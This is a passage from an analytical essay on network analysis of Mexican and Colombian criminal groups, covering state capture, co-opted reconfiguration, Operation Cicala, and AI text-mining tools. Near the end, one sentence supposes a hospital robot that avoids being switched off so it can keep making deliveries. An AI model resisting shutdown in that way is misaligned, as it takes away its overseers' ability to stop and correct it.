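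Mexico's security ministry instead regarded "El Doctor" and "El Chango Méndez" as the main leaders, and El Tío and La Tuta as coordinators. The authorities captured Méndez in June 2011, but La Tuta led a breakaway group, the Knights Templar, which became a military priority for the Mexican state. Garay and Salcedo-Albarán argue that something like this was foreseeable from the model, because deleting Méndez from it barely changes the network's structure. This counts in the method's favour, but they wrote after the split, and a forecast that named La Tuta beforehand would have been much better evidence.

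A high score also doesn't show that someone gives the orders. Garay Salamanca and colleagues note that a boss with many direct contacts is dangerously exposed, and that an ideal criminal network would put a relatively unknown person in the middle of the information flow. A boss who deals with everyone through a single trusted deputy will look unimportant on the map.

### State capture and co-opted State reconfiguration

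The maps are meant to show what crime does to institutions. In *state capture*, outside groups shape laws and public decisions for their own gain. Research on it in the 1990s dealt mainly with companies in Eastern Europe that bribed lawmakers for tax or regulatory favours. Garay and Salcedo-Albarán thought this left out much of what happened in Colombia and Mexico, where armed groups and traffickers also manipulated institutions. These groups often used threats, and they wanted social acceptance and protection from prosecution as well as money.

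They use *co-opted State reconfiguration* for a more advanced process in which lawful and unlawful actors reshape institutions together, from inside as well as outside. A politician who wants votes may approach a militia, or a militia may approach a politician. They describe the result as a market in which each side lacks some power that the other can supply. A mayor controls contracts and appointments, while a commander can mobilise or frighten voters. Once they make a deal, either can ruin the other by revealing it.

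The oil-producing Colombian province of Casanare is their clearest example. In the 2010 analysis of a paramilitary network there, the hub was the mayor of a small town, Monterrey, and the bridge was the paramilitary commander. The mayor and three paramilitaries accounted for 47.8% of all the links. Coercion made up 40% of the relationships, commitments of political support 31%, and commitments about administration 16%. One such commitment gave the paramilitaries control of half a municipality's budget. In another, the group demanded good management of the health system and then took credit for the improvement.

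Salcedo-Albarán and Garay (2012), in *Eduardo Salcedo-Albarán & Luis Jorge Garay @ Small Wars Journal*, call the mayor a "gray" agent, someone whose office and actual function don't match. A traffic officer who takes bribes is a lower-level example. Legislators can be gray agents too. Salcedo-Albarán told Vice that the AUC supported around 35 to 40 percent of the legislators elected to Colombia's Congress in 2002. This creates a paradox, because the rule of law requires citizens to obey the statutes those legislators passed, yet obedience may serve the criminals who backed them.

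In *Network analysis in the study of the links between the Sinaloa cartel*, Bahena Armillas (2024) argues that during Felipe Calderón's presidency of Mexico, the cartel dealt only with the enforcement bodies it needed to keep operating and did not co-opt every institution. This finding is a good reason not to infer from one corrupt police force that a cartel has taken over the whole government. Garay and Salcedo-Albarán could agree, since they treat a completely reconfigured state as a theoretical benchmark that no country has reached.

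### Is it enough to arrest the boss?

Salcedo-Albaran and Garay (2014) argued in *Small Wars Journal* that capturing the most visible leaders usually just makes a criminal network change. They called for political and institutional reforms and for effective controls inside the police. La Familia's later history fits their claim about capturing leaders. In July 2026, fifteen years after Méndez's capture, police in Mexico City arrested an alleged member of a cell linked to the organisation, according to InSight Crime, which reports on organised crime in the Americas. However, a group that still uses the name may be very different from the original.

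An Italian investigation, Operation Cicala, provides a better test, because police kept wiretapping the rest of the network for a year after a key trafficker was arrested. The network brought drugs from Spain to Italy. The trafficker, who had both the most links and the highest betweenness, went to jail in June 2009. This was unplanned, as another police force was also watching him and closed its own case first.

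In the 217 days before the arrest, the network had organised nine consignments of cocaine and one of hashish. In the next 197 days it completed one consignment, of 6.8 kilos of cocaine. The remaining traffickers had lost the arrested man's Romanian suppliers and his transport company's trucks, and their average number of links fell from 4.63 to 3.24. They then partly recovered, moving drugs by car and organising three more shipments between March and June 2010, although the police seized the last. The network ended in July 2010, when police arrested most of its members.

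So the arrest did more damage than "usually it only generates evolution" suggests, but it did not end the network. The arrest may not explain the whole slump, since the police also seized about half of the early consignments. The case also doesn't support the second part of the argument, because a large number of arrests, not political reform, finally stopped this group. Reform may matter more, though, where the traffickers' partners include the mayor and the police.

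### What court files leave out

Garay Salamanca and colleagues distinguish "judicial truth" from the wider social truth, and accept that new evidence would change their models. One of their Mexican networks, with 110 people and 193 links, was built from a single testimony, so the best-connected person in it was the witness, who knew everyone he mentioned. The analysts deleted him, and the cartel's boss became both hub and bridge. This was sensible but only a partial correction, because the network still contains only the people and dealings that the witness knew about and chose to describe.

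Coding also introduces errors. In the same chapter, the shares of the types of relationship add up to 118.9%. The list is supposed to run from the largest share to the smallest, yet bribery comes second with 45.6%, after a category with 28.3%. The figure may be a misprint for 25.6%, which would restore the order and bring the total to 98.9%. The discrepancy matters because the authors use the balance between bribes and political agreements to decide whether a case is ordinary corruption, State capture or reconfiguration. The study of La Familia has a similar problem. Its best-connected public servant is a policeman in one list and a mayor in another, and its conclusions depend partly on which offices the network reached.

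Appearing on the map doesn't prove that someone committed a crime. Garay and Salcedo-Albarán warn that a person may be there because of coercion, or for entirely innocent reasons. Mexican authorities detained 35 mayors over alleged ties to La Familia, and appeal courts later freed all those whom prosecutors had charged. The acquittals could reflect weak prosecutions, as Garay and Salcedo-Albarán seem to suspect, or weak evidence, in which case some of the map's links may also be wrong.

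### What software and AI do

In 2010, people did the reading and coding, and software drew the graphs and calculated the scores. The group later built its own programs to speed up the coding and reduce mistakes. The Vortex Foundation reports that its methods have supported judges in Colombia, where the Supreme Court adopted the concepts of criminal networks and co-optation in a final sentence against a paramilitary commander.

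Machine learning has since taken over some of the reading. SciVortex describes VORISOMA, which a related company sells, as a set of AI tools that turn large bodies of text into graphs for analysis. The group trained the models on more than ten years of its own research data. In its most recent account, from about 2025, SciVortex adds ARCON, an AI system that downloads and structures media material, while VORISOMA maps the actors and their relationships. According to George Mason University (2025), a team there is also using language-processing models to automatically map and analyze human-smuggling networks, with data going back to the 1980s.

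Automation makes it possible to read far more, but a program can confuse people's names. In the 2015 book, one woman has five other names in the authorities' records, and a program that missed this would split her into six people with a few links each. Merging different people may be worse. "El Doctor" is the alias of both a leader of La Familia and a Colombian trafficker in Mexico City. A program that merged the two men would create a go-between who does not exist, and he might well have the highest betweenness on the map. News articles that repeat one police statement can also look like several independent sources.

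### Does any of this connect with the Edge essay?

The network books draw no connection with the essay and could hardly have done so, because the first came out in 2010 and the authors signed the introduction to the other in August 2014, months before Edge published its answers. In the Vice interview, Salcedo-Albarán said he needs computers because a human brain can't make sense of thousands of names, dates, places and facts, but he spoke of tools and algorithms, not thinking machines. He does connect crime with the brain and emotion, but any further link to the essay is the reader's inference.

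A program like VORISOMA, which reads testimony and infers who bribed whom, is a thinking machine in Hannay's modest sense. Its assigned goal is an accurate graph, and it can do the work without caring whether the graph is right. The defendants do care, which is a reason for someone to check its output. But the program's usefulness does not settle any question about consciousness, and the product is not evidence of what its maker thought about machine minds in 2015.

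Emotion is closer to Salcedo-Albarán's own concerns. His 2007 book is titled *Corrupción, Cerebro y Sentimientos* (corruption, brain and feelings), and in his 2017 answer about the brainstem he complained that social scientists overrate the constancy of reason. The network research fits awkwardly with this view, because in 2010 he and his co-authors assumed that successful criminals make rational judgments to maximise benefits and avoid detection. Feelings appear mainly as a type of link. Emotional and family ties made up 6% of the relationships in Casanare, including an official's attachment to a paramilitary whom the official then favoured. The map records that attachment but doesn't explain why this official gave in to it when another might not have.

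The coercion in Casanare suggests a contrast with machines, though Salcedo-Albarán doesn't draw it in the network books. A threat works on a mayor because the mayor has a life and a family to lose, whereas the hospital robot would avoid being switched off only so that it could make its deliveries.

It is less clear whether a network, as well as its members, can have interests. Garay and Salcedo-Albarán allow a point on the map to stand for a firm, and say that a group can have a collective purpose that can be judged morally. Their definition of co-opted State reconfiguration likewise refers to organisations that want political and legal validation for "their interests". This resembles Hillis's remark that corporations have developed goals of their own. But the Italian traffickers could have replaced lost members and found new transport, as they did, without caring about the network itself,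 because each only had to want the next payment.

Unlike a tree, a criminal network has a boundary only where an analyst draws one. Garay and Salcedo-Albarán acknowledge that the choice of which actions to count is arbitrary. They also could not tell, when La Tuta's faction left La Familia, whether the Knights Templar were the old structure under a new command or a new structure that had grown up inside it. The difference between surviving and being replaced matters enormously to a person, but for La Familia it seems to depend on how one describes the split. It is therefore hard to see how the network itself, as opposed to the people in it, could have had anything to lose.
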